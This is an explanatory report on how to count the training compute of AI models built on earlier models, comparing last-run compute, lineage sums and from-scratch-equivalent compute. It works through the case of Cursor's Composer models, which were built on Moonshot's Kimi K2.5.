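# Counting training compute when AI models are built on earlier models

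## Training compute, and why new models start from old ones

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers and regulators treat it as a rough gauge of capability because language models trained with more compute have generally performed better. Counting it is simple when a developer trains a model once, from scratch. Many developers now start from an existing model, their own or someone else's, and train it further. A declaration (a developer's or state's statement of how much compute went into a model) can then cover only the latest round of training or every round since the first, and the two numbers can differ greatly.

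### Weights, tokens and checkpoints

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. The procedure takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at every position computes a probability for each token that might come next. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are too. Training software compares the model's predictions on real text with the tokens that actually follow, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct token more likely.

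Training begins with pretraining on a broad mixture of text, which is usually the longest stage. Post-training then turns the text predictor into a usable assistant. Developers train it on worked examples of good answers, then reward it for outputs that succeed. *Notes on Midtraining* (Wolfe, 2026) describes extra stages that have been added between the two. Continued pretraining resumes next-token training from a model that has already finished pretraining, usually to specialise it. Midtraining is much the same, except that the developer planned it as a late stage of the original run. Wolfe concedes that the boundary is blurry and that papers use the words inconsistently. This makes declarations harder to interpret, because one developer may present as a new model what another counts as the end of a run.

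Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. Anthropic calls them "snapshots" in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and tested several before release. Because a checkpoint holds what the model has learned so far, anyone with the file can continue training from that point, or take the training in a different direction, without repeating the earlier computation.

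### Counting the operations

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, gives the standard shortcut. Running a model forward on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out afterwards how to change each weight costs about twice as much again, so four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

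C = 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats. *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) includes a modest-sized model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 6.9 billion × 138 billion, or about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

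For recent models that use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, P should count only the active parameters, meaning those that each token passes through. Solar Open 2, from the South Korean company Upstage, has 250 billion parameters, of which 15 billion are active for any one token (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026). It trained on about 11.9 trillion tokens, so the formula gives roughly 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 250 billion parameters would give 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly seventeen times too high.

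Outsiders who do not know the token count can estimate training compute from the hardware instead. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and a utilisation rate, typically 30 to 50 per cent for large runs. For example, OpenAI trained the image model iGPT-L for roughly 2,500 chip-days on chips with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. At an assumed 30 per cent utilisation, the estimate is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Even the estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" have an error margin of a factor of three in either direction.

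### From compute to loss

Compute would be of interest mainly to accountants if it did not say something about the model that comes out. The connection runs through loss, the error of a model's next-token predictions on text it has not trained on, where lower is better. Researchers have found that loss follows a fairly regular formula, a scaling law:

L = A × D^(−a) + B × N^(−b) + E

N is the number of parameters, the same as P when every token uses all of them. The first term shrinks as the model is trained on more text, and the second shrinks as the model gets bigger. E is a floor that no amount of training can get below, because language is not fully predictable. Researchers fit A, B, a, b and E to the results of small training runs and then extrapolate to larger ones.

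Compute does not appear in the formula, but it is easy to bring in. Gadre and colleagues assume that a and b are equal, since earlier work found them roughly so. Write M for the number of training tokens per parameter, D divided by N, and use C = 6ND to replace both D and N. What comes out is

L = E + K × C^(−a/2), with K = 6^(a/2) × (A × M^(−a/2) + B × M^(a/2))

For a fixed M, then, the loss above the floor falls as a power of compute. With an illustrative exponent a of 0.3, each doubling of compute removes about 10 per cent of this reducible loss, and halving it takes around a hundred times the compute.

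K also depends on how the developer splits compute between parameters and training tokens. Too few tokens per parameter make the first term of K large, and too many make the second large. The best ratio in Gadre and colleagues' experiments was near 20, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model above has exactly 20. Developers often deliberately overtrain a model, meaning that they use far more tokens than its size calls for, because a smaller model takes less compute to run afterwards. Gadre and colleagues trained one model with 1.4 billion parameters on 900 billion tokens, about 640 per parameter. By the 6PD formula, this took 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a third more than the 6.9-billion-parameter model. So even among models that start from random weights, equal compute does not guarantee equal loss, although a reader who also knows P and D can correct for the difference.

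Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models from scratch on three collections of web text. They fitted the law to a handful of small runs that used 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, then used it to predict the loss of the overtrained model, which took about 300 times as much compute. This is good evidence for the law's shape, but only for models that start from random weights and train on a single, steady mixture of data.

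### From loss to benchmark scores

Nobody buys a model for its loss. Gadre and colleagues therefore tested whether loss predicts performance on benchmarks, using the average error rate over 17 standard tests of things like reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. They fitted

Err = ε − k × exp(−γ × L)

where ε, k and γ again come from the data. Error falls as loss falls, and it falls faster the lower the loss already is. Using runs that cost a twentieth as much, they predicted the average error of the 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point. Scores on individual tests were harder to predict, and the relation held among models that shared the same training data.

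Because the curve steepens, a small difference in loss can come with a large difference in what a model can do. The Upstage team saw this when it compared its new architecture with its old one on a small test model. By its figures, the separate design changes together cut the tokens needed to reach a given loss by about a fifth, if their effects multiply. But the old design needed 671 billion tokens to score 0.55 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while the new one needed 210 billion, less than a third as many.

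Epoch AI, working from a database, reaches a similar view. Within a family of models that share a recipe but differ in scale, compute predicts benchmark gains well. Across families with different data and methods, the correlation is weaker but still present.

That is enough to make compute estimates attractive to people who cannot examine the model itself. A regulator can ask for one before training has finished, when there is nothing yet to test, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimates appeal even more to rival states. A state will probably never get to test a model that another country keeps inside its own data centres, but it may be able to estimate the chips and running time used, calculate compute from those, and infer something about the model's capability. Upstage's report opens with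 the remark that frontier models "have become a matter of national capability", and governments that agree will want to know what models other countries have.

### Why developers reuse checkpoints

The most obvious reason to start from an old model is money. Upstage writes that it initialised Solar Open 2 from its predecessor, Solar Open 1, because training a model of several hundred billion parameters from scratch is costly. The two architectures differ so much that only 5.69 billion parameters carried over, 2.3 per cent of the new model. To test whether this helped, the team trained a slightly smaller model twice, changing only the starting weights. The model reached a training loss of 1.8 after 12.6 billion tokens with the transferred weights and after 21.5 billion with random weights. The saving of about 9 billion tokens is small next to the nearly 12 trillion on which Solar Open 2 was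 trained. The test covered only the start of training, where an advantage is easiest to see, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage lasts to the end.

Starting from an existing model saves time as well as money, because training on fewer tokens takes fewer days on the same machines. Experiments also need less compute when they start from a checkpoint. Wolfe describes a study in which researchers looked for the best data mixture for the end of pretraining by rerunning only the last 10 to 20 per cent of pretraining for each candidate.

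The remaining reason is to train on newer or more specialised data than the original model had. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), a technical report on models for Southeast Asian languages, describes how developers continued pretraining two of NVIDIA's openly available Nemotron 3 base models on question answering, mathematics, code and parallel translations. They wanted better coverage of the region's languages while keeping the base models' reasoning and coding ability. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, similarly built Composer 2 on another company's model, Kimi K2.5.

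DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the best-documented example of a company extending its own model. According to its August 2025 model card, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base starts from the original V3 base checkpoint. The company collected additional long documents and trained on 630 billion tokens in texts of up to about 32,000 tokens, then on another 209 billion in texts of up to about 128,000. V3.1 has 37 billion active parameters, so the formula gives 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP for this extension. The card omits the token count for V3's own pretraining, which is in the separate V3 report.

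### What the closed laboratories disclose

DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Upstage publish their weights, and their reports usually say openly which earlier models they built on. Companies that keep their weights private disclose less, and much of what they do disclose is written to meet legal requirements. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes a "model dependencies" field, where a provider that has modified a model already on the EU market names that model.

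Google's answers are the most informative. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) adds that every later model in the family, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, builds on Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind (2026) names Gemini 3.5 Flash as the base of Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for controlling robots, which makes three generations in under a year. Google does not explain whether each new model copies the older model's weights, trains on its outputs, or does something else, and it gives no compute figure for any step.

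OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) describes the model as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", and the summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (both 2026) use the same words. Taken at face value, that wording rules out ordinary continued pretraining from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. It is less clear whether it rules out a partial transfer such as Upstage's, where a new model takes a few per cent of its weights from an old one and then goes through full pretraining. Each summary also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so a successor can appear without a statement of its own.

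Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists model dependencies as "Not applicable". The model's *System Card* (2026), published a day later, calls it "an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8". The two are compatible if "upgrade" refers only to the product. The "Not applicable" entry suggests that Opus 5 did not start from Opus 4.8's weights, but the template asks only about models already on the EU market, so Opus 5 could have started from an unreleased checkpoint. Anthropic's account of training data and process for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 doesn't name a parent model or give a compute figure.

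None of these summaries would let an outsider compute 6PD. OpenAI and Anthropic put their text data in the top size band, "more than 10 trillion tokens", and leave out parameter counts. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker by the research group AI Accountability Lab, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that, in the group's preliminary view, need a summary but have none.

### Two models, one figure

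Suppose a developer trains a new model with 37 billion parameters, all of them active, from random weights on 839 billion tokens. This takes 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the ratio of about 23 tokens per parameter is close to optimal for that much compute. If the developer declares only its last run, and DeepSeek does the same for V3.1-Base, the two declarations are identical. But V3.1-Base also learned from all the text in V3's pretraining before the extension, and a scaling law applied only to the declared tokens would leave that text out.

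Readers can also make the opposite error. DeepSeek reports that V3.1, answering without extended reasoning, solved 66.0 per cent of the software tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, against 45.4 per cent for an earlier V3 release. Both the extension and new post-training contributed to that gain. A reader who credited the whole 66.0 per cent to the extension's 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP would greatly underestimate the compute needed to reach that score, and might expect a similar score from any other developer who declared the same amount.

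## Which models count as ancestors, and three ways to add up their compute

To compare two declarations, a reader has to know which earlier training went into each model and how the developer added up the compute. "Built on an earlier model" can mean that the developer copied every weight, copied 2 per cent of them, trained the new model on the earlier one's answers, or only learned from the earlier model's mistakes.

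### Drawing the lineage

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) proposes drawing all public models as one graph. Each model is a node, and an arrow leads from one model to another if someone made the second by transforming the first's weights, for example by fine-tuning. Most of the arrows are unknown, so Horwitz and colleagues want machine-learning methods that infer them from the models themselves.

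For adding up compute, it works better to make each node a training run. A run starts from random or inherited weights, ends in a checkpoint, and has a compute figure. An arrow goes from run X to run Y if Y used something X produced. A model's lineage is its final run plus every run that leads to it through one or more arrows.

Training runs make better nodes than models for two reasons. First, developers sometimes branch off from the middle of a run, and then only the part before the branch belongs to the new model's lineage. The run can be split at that checkpoint into two nodes. Second, models also train on their own output. Moonshot AI had its Kimi K2 model rank its own answers late in training and rewarded it according to the ranking (*Kimi K2*, 2025). If the nodes were models, K2 would be its own ancestor, but with runs as nodes, an earlier part of K2's training feeds a later one. Every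 arrow then points forward in time, and tracing the arrows backwards eventually leads to runs that started from random weights.

### Weights, outputs and know-how

In a weight link, the later run starts from all or only a few of the weights, the numbers that the earlier run produced. For example, Upstage carried 2.3 per cent of Solar Open 2's parameters over from the previous model. In an output link, the later model trains on something the earlier one generated, such as answers, rewritten documents or grades. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, creates output links. In a know-how link, only what people learned passes on, such as a good training schedule or the fact that some design fails.

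An ancestor is an earlier model that passed on weights or outputs. Passing on know-how alone doesn't count, mainly because there would be no natural place to stop counting. Kimi K2's designers followed much of the layout of DeepSeek-V3, including its 61 layers and 8 active experts per token. They raised the total number of experts from 256 to 384, halved the number of attention heads (the components that relate tokens to one another), and trained the weights themselves. If borrowing a design counted, Kimi K2's total would have to include the compute of DeepSeek-V3 and of every model DeepSeek had learned from. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose rules for what developers should report. They accept that basic research is a grey area, and would require developers to explain such choices in an itemised report that others can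 audit.

Abandoned branches are harder to classify. Suppose a run goes wrong, and the developer returns to last week's checkpoint and tries again with gentler settings. The discarded week left no weights in the final model, so it lies outside the lineage. Casper and colleagues would count it anyway, along with other discarded branches, because they want to measure how much the developer spent, and a developer who may omit such work can hide a large part of a project. For predicting what the final model can do, the failed week matters only through what the developer learned from it. Exclusion is harder to justify when a developer trains five branches and keeps the best, because comparing it with the other four improved the result, even though they contributed nothing else. The definition still excludes those four, and a careful developer would list them separately.

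A smaller problem is that it can be unclear which checkpoint of a run a later model started from. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K2.5, continued from "a near-end Kimi K2 checkpoint", according to the company's report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, gives the starting point as Kimi-K2-Base, the published version. These may be different points on one run. Near the end of pretraining, Moonshot trained K2 on 400 billion tokens at a reduced learning rate and then on 60 billion tokens in longer texts. A checkpoint taken before these two stages would leave out about 3 per cent of K2's tokens, whereas one taken halfway through a run would leave out half.

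A teacher model counts as an ancestor because the new model trains on its outputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which they say DeepSeek produced partly by distilling the more powerful DeepSeek-R1. They add that V3's widely quoted budget of 6 million dollars excludes R1's compute. Kimi K2.5 also has teachers, since its fine-tuning examples came from K2, a reasoning version called K2 Thinking, and in-house specialist models. K2 is already an ancestor through its weights, but the others are new ancestors.

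Other outputs contribute less. Moonshot used a language model to rephrase some of K2's training documents. It used K2 to check K2.5's answers to visual puzzles, so K2 supplied only a verdict. It also trained K2.5's image-reading component by connecting it to a smaller language model, Moonlight, and correcting the component until Moonlight could caption the images. According to Cursor's product page *Composer*, the company used earlier versions of its Composer models to install and configure the software environments used to train newer ones. A workable test for counting an earlier model as an ancestor is whether its output became part of the text the later model learned to produce, or part of the signal that corrected it. The rephraser, the puzzle checker and Moonlight pass this test, but the old Composer versions do not, because they only set up the environments.

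The test identifies ancestors but doesn't determine how much of their compute to count. A sum would include all of a teacher's compute whether the teacher supplied a million verdicts or half the training text. It therefore makes sense to add up the compute of ancestors linked through weights first and list the teachers' compute on a separate line.

### Last-run compute, lineage sum and from-scratch-equivalent compute

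Last-run compute covers only the final developer's training, from the checkpoint it started with to the model it released. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, this is the 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP of the extension. The lineage sum adds the compute of every run in the lineage. It counts each run once, even if several paths lead back to it. This matters most when developers merge models that share an ancestor.

From-scratch-equivalent compute starts from the result. It is the compute that a model trained from random weights would need to reach the same loss as the successor. To calculate it, researchers fit the scaling law to models trained from scratch, this time writing it directly in terms of compute:

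L = E + A × C^(−a)

A now stands for the whole constant in front of compute (K in the earlier version of the law), and a for the exponent on compute itself, which is half the earlier a. Subtracting E and solving for C gives

C_eq = (A / (L − E))^(1/a)

The researchers then measure the successor's loss, put it in as L, and read off C_eq.

Comparing this figure with the compute that the developers actually spent gives the credited share:

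r = (C_eq − C_new) / C_ancestor

C_new is the compute of the last run, and C_ancestor is the compute of everything before it. Suppose an ancestor took 3 units of compute and the last run took 1. If the successor is as good as a from-scratch model trained with 4 units, r is 1, so all of the ancestor's compute survives and C_eq equals the lineage sum. If the successor only matches a from-scratch model trained with 1 unit, r is 0, and starting from the ancestor was no better than starting from random weights. If it matches one trained with 0.7 units, r is −0.1, which means the inherited weights were a worse starting point than random ones. The share can also exceed 1, for example when the new training data are much better than the data behind the fitted law.

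Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues used an earlier version of this idea in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). They fine-tuned pretrained models and estimated how much data a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss if trained from scratch. They subtracted the fine-tuning data from this amount and called the difference the effective data transferred. At a fixed model size, compute is proportional to tokens, so the effective data transferred is the numerator of r in different units.

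They found that when fine-tuning data are scarce, the transferred amount follows a power law in the model's size and in the amount of fine-tuning data, and that pretraining in effect multiplies the fine-tuning data. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) restates that result and uses a similar law to measure the gap between two kinds of text. If pretraining multiplies the new data, r is not a fixed property of the ancestor, because it grows as the developer fine-tunes on more data. An ancestor can also be very useful even when r is low. Suppose a model is pretrained on 1 trillion tokens and fine-tuned on 1 billion tokens of legal text, and a from-scratch model would need 20 billion tokens of legal text to match it. The ancestor has made the new data twenty times as useful, but r is only 19 billion divided by 1 trillion, or about 0.02.

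Three choices should be stated with any C_eq. One is the text used to measure the loss. After more training on code, a model may match the code loss of a from-scratch model trained with a very large amount of compute, but the poetry loss of one trained with less. The successor's credited share then differs between code and poetry. Hernandez and colleagues make the related point that the closeness of two kinds of text is directed, meaning that pretraining on prose may help with code more than pretraining on code helps with prose.

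The result also depends on the design of the from-scratch models used to fit the law. In small experiments, Moonshot's researchers varied the total number of experts while keeping the number of active ones fixed. To reach a loss of 1.5, models with 8 times as many experts as each token uses needed 1.69 times as much compute as models with 48 times as many. If someone fitted the law to the less efficient design, a model with the more efficient design would appear to have used 1.69 times its actual compute, even if it had no ancestor.

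The remaining choice is how precisely to measure L − E. With a = 0.15, in line with the illustrative exponent above, a 1 per cent error in L − E changes C_eq by about 7 per cent. That shifts r by around 0.09 if the ancestor makes up three quarters of the lineage sum, but by more than 0.4 if it makes up only 15 per cent, which makes the measurement nearly useless.

### The case for each count

The argument for last-run compute is that strong open models are available to everybody, so most developers can start from about the same place. Differences between their finished models must then come from what each developer adds, which that developer knows. Last-run compute should therefore rank the models built on a common base.

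Fireworks AI, which runs part of Cursor's training infrastructure, writes in *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* that Kimi K2.5 gave Composer 2 general coding ability but that most gains came from post-training. Some of the scores in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) support that. On CursorBench, a test that Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions, K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line tasks, the scores were 47.3 and 61.7. The gain is less clear on SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists of bug fixes in several programming languages. Composer 2 scored 73.7 there, while K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's setup but 73.0 according to Moonshot. Cursor trained Composer 2 inside its own tool, so one would expect the largest gain on Cursor's own test.

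Ranking successors of one base by this count doesn't show how capable they are overall, since V3.1-Base can have the same figure as a much weaker model trained from scratch. The count is also easy to manipulate. A developer can stop a run a day before the end, save the checkpoint, and count the final day as a new model's training. The count depends on company structure too. If the final developer bought the maker of its base model, "its own training" would increase even though the model hadn't changed.

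Casper and colleagues propose a method that gives a total close to last-run compute, but for different reasons. They want developers to count everything upstream, including teachers, except open resources they obtained for free. They argue that the records behind such resources are often inconsistent and that anyone can have that level of capability with no effort. A developer could exploit this exemption by publishing its own half-trained model and resuming from it, so they suggest still counting anything the same developer released within, say, six months before the project began. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer. That would matter to Cursor, which used K2.5 under a commercial agreement, although a licence to use a finished model is probably not the joint development they have in mind.

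The case for the lineage sum starts with a single training run, in which more compute lowers the loss as the scaling law describes. Saving the model and loading it again doesn't change what it has learned, so a run cut in two ends where the uncut run would have, and adding the compute of the two pieces gives the right figure. The same is true of a successor model if it simply continues a run that was cut at the handover. Splitting a run can't lower the lineage sum, and nobody needs to test the model to calculate it.

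The last step is the weakest, because developers usually change something when they build on an earlier model. Moonshot added images and raised the share of code when it went from K2 to K2.5, and Upstage kept only a small fraction of the old weights. A model may lose some of what it knew when the data change, and experiments on continued pretraining measure how much. Even if the model forgets nothing, all the stages train a model of one size. A developer who had the whole budget from the start would probably have chosen a larger model and got a lower loss. The sum therefore overstates the from-scratch equivalent, just as the compute of an overtrained model does.

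From-scratch-equivalent compute (C_eq) is calculated from a model's loss, not its training history. Loss predicts benchmark scores reasonably well among models with similar training data. The fitted law matches each loss to a single amount of from-scratch compute, so C_eq puts every model on one scale. Cursor's researchers found some evidence that loss predicts performance in a setting close to practice. They gave a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, three different amounts of continued pretraining on code. Each version then went through the same brief fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Versions with lower loss before reinforcement learning earned higher reward afterwards. These are only three data points from one model, but C_eq depends on this relationship.

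C_eq misses the reinforcement learning itself, which can raise scores without teaching the model to predict ordinary text any better. After Moonshot ran reinforcement learning on visual tasks, K2.5's scores on three text-only tests rose by about two points each, a gain that may not show up in the loss on web text. C_eq also depends on the model's final loss, which can't be measured until training ends, and anyone with the access to measure it could test the model's abilities directly. C_eq is more useful to researchers, who can measure r in experiments and share it with people who see only a declaration. Those people can then estimate C_new + r × C_ancestor. If r is between 0 and 1, the result falls between the last-run compute and the lineage sum.

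### How Kimi turned up inside Composer

Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026) describes a launch focused on benchmark scores, low prices and new reinforcement learning techniques. The announcement did not mention Kimi. A developer soon found evidence that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, and attention moved from the scores to attribution and licensing. According to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users had spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor to explain.

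Moonshot responded on 20 March with a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. It congratulated Cursor, confirmed that K2.5 provided the foundation, and said Cursor used the model through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. The same day, Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger wrote, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog." Sanger (2026) explained that Cursor had compared many base models by their loss, found K2.5 the strongest, and then applied continued pretraining and "high-compute RL (a 4x scale-up)". He did not specify the baseline for the 4x figure.

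Cursor has been open about the base since then. Its technical report names K2.5, and Rush thanks the Kimi team in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Composer 2.5 came out on 18 May 2026 (handyai, 2026, *Model Drop*), and its announcement named K2.5. Cursor had made the original disclosure only because people looked closely at a product that was already on sale.

During the same episode, Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, put the base model's share of the compute at about a quarter. eWEEK took this to mean a quarter of the compute behind the final model, with the rest coming from Cursor's own training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) reported it as a quarter of the pretraining. The arithmetic helps to choose between these two readings.

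### Adding up the chain

Moonshot's reports give the inputs for the first two models, K2 and K2.5. Moonshot pretrained K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. It trained K2.5, which has the same number of active parameters, jointly on text and images for an "additional 15T" tokens. The two totals are so close that a reader could take them for the same tokens, but "additional" indicates that they are separate. Kimi, Moonshot's product site, likewise describes continued pretraining on about 15 trillion tokens.

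By the 6PD formula, K2 took 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and K2.5's own run took 2.9 × 10²⁴. K2.5's weight-link sum is therefore about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice its last-run compute. The smaller stages hardly change this. K2.5's long-text stage, at 500 billion and then 200 billion tokens, adds about 5 per cent to its run. Training the image component on about 1 trillion tokens adds less than 1 per cent, even including the compute for running Moonlight alongside it, because the component has only around 400 million parameters. The sum leaves out the reinforcement learning that Moonshot did on both models.

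The estimate of Cursor's part in Composer 2's compute depends on what Robinson meant by "base", which may have been K2.5's own run or both Moonshot runs. If a quarter of the total is K2.5's run alone, Cursor's part is three times 2.9 × 10²⁴, or 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. His total then excludes K2, and adding it brings Moonshot's share of the lineage to about 40 per cent. If he meant both runs, Cursor's part is 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP falls between these two estimates.

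The Decoder's version looks unlikely. If a quarter of the pretraining came from the base, Cursor's continued pretraining would have needed at least 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as K2.5's own run. That is a lot for a stage Cursor describes as specialising the model in code. Reinforcement learning would add further compute.

Cursor gives a clearer breakdown for Composer 2.5. It states on its product page that 85 per cent of the model's compute went into "additional training and RL", next to a chart that also has entries for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. AI Insight Log, in *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, reads the chart as 7.5 per cent for each, so the base covers both Moonshot runs. Moonshot's two pretraining runs used 15.5 and 15 trillion tokens, and the equal shares suggest that Cursor estimated them from token counts and ignored Moonshot's reinforcement learning. If the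 base's 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 15 per cent of the total, the total is 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

All the figures in this table are estimates. The lineage sums follow weight links only.

| Model | Last-run compute (FLOP) | Lineage sum (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Composer 2, if "base" means K2.5's run alone | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2, if "base" means both Moonshot runs | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
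| Composer 2.5 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |

The Composer rows are much less certain than the Kimi rows. "About a quarter" could mean anything from 20 to 30 per cent, and for that reason alone, Cursor's part could be anywhere from 2.3 to 4 times the base. Cursor also had a commercial reason to make the base look small, because it had just been criticised for leaving it out. If Cursor counted the base the same way both times, Composer 2 belongs in the higher row, and Cursor's own compute roughly doubled between the two models. This is the more likely reading, but the published ratios aren't enough to confirm it.

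"Base" may also include more than pretraining. The K2.5 checkpoint that Moonshot published had already been post-trained. If Cursor started from that checkpoint, its model inherited reinforcement learning whose compute is not in the table.

Composer 2.5 is a sibling of Composer 2 in this graph. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that both build on the same K2.5 checkpoint, so Composer 2's own compute does not belong in Composer 2.5's sum. The wording doesn't quite rule out that Cursor reused Composer 2's continued pretraining, in which case the two models would share some of the 85 per cent.

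### Why 6PD does not fit reinforcement learning

Much of Cursor's compute went into reinforcement learning, where the formula 6PD would give the wrong answer even if Cursor published its token counts. Pretraining uses existing text, but in reinforcement learning the model first has to write its own attempts, called rollouts. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, on top of the usual 6 for training on it. If the developer trains once on every token the model writes, the total is about 8PD, and the formula misses a quarter of it. The formula also leaves out the roughly 2 operations per parameter used to write each token of a discarded attempt, because D doesn't include those tokens.

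Running other models during training also adds compute. Moonshot used separate models to grade K2.5's answers, and frozen copies of K2.5 to carry out subtasks while it trained the coordinating model. The formula is less accurate for long texts, because it counts parameters and largely ignores the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones. Moonshot calculated that at 128,000 tokens, doubling the number of attention heads would raise the compute for running the model by 83 per cent.

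Estimating Cursor's compute from its hardware is also difficult. Cursor generated its rollouts on Fireworks' platform, in data centres in the United States and Europe, and trained on separate machines. Counting only the training cluster would miss the compute used to generate rollouts, and it isn't clear whether Cursor's percentages include that compute. Cursor also did part of the calculation with four-bit numbers, and chips perform far more operations per second in that format than in the longer formats most estimates assume.

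The choice of count matters more when the ancestors' share of the compute is larger. For K2.5, the lineage sum is twice the last-run compute. For Composer 2.5, it is only 18 per cent higher. That difference is well within the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for its confident estimates, so the uncertainty about reinforcement learning is a bigger problem than the uncertainty about Kimi.

Cursor has since become part of SpaceX, as Cursor (2026) announced in August, and Bonifacic (2026) reported in November that its product is now called Grok Build. With Composer 2.5, Cursor had also announced a larger model that it was training from scratch with SpaceXAI, "using 10x more total compute". Because that model has no ancestors, its last-run compute equals its lineage sum. But the baseline for the "10x" is ambiguous. The total is about 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP if Cursor was multiplying its own share of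 Composer 2.5's compute, and 3.9 × 10²⁶ if it was multiplying the compute of the whole lineage.

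## Continued pretraining: how much of the earlier compute still shows

To estimate C_new + r × C_ancestor, an outsider needs a value for r, the credited share. It is easiest to measure in continued pretraining, where the successor has the same size and design as its ancestor and only the training text changes. Researchers have run this experiment many times, mostly on small models. Their results imply that r, measured on the new kind of text, is usually well below 1 and can be negative.

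### What happens when training resumes

Continued pretraining starts from the ancestor's weights. Training software also keeps an optimizer state, made up of running averages of the recent corrections to each weight. Developers who start from someone else's published model usually have only the weights, so these averages restart from zero. Some researchers discard the averages on purpose. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, reset the optimizer each time they switched a model to a new language, because a sudden change of data can otherwise make training unstable.

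The developer then has to choose a learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. In a typical pretraining run, the rate rises quickly to a peak, stays there, and falls near the end so that the model can settle. Liew and Kato (2025), in *From Acceleration to Saturation*, cut it to a tenth of its peak over roughly the last 10 per cent of each run. Such small updates are poorly suited to learning a new subject, so developers usually raise the rate again when they resume training. The loss often rises at first, then falls. When Liew and Kato instead kept the rate at its final low value for a model of about 100 million parameters, they got a worse loss on code.

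Restarting with too high a learning rate also does damage. Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, continued the pretraining of an 8-billion-parameter model on 55 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. At the learning rate they had predicted to be best, the model averaged 51.3 over nine benchmarks. At ten times that rate, it averaged 47.6, and its score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 40.7 to 31.1. The researchers suspect that the large steps disrupted what the model had learned in its earlier pretraining.

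Even with a good learning rate, the model tends to get worse at predicting the old kind of text, because the new training doesn't reward it for keeping that ability. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In *Breaking Language Barriers*, Zheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on English and then only on Chinese. Its loss on English rose from 2.40 to 3.68, which is equivalent to going from about 11 equally likely candidates for each next token to about 40.

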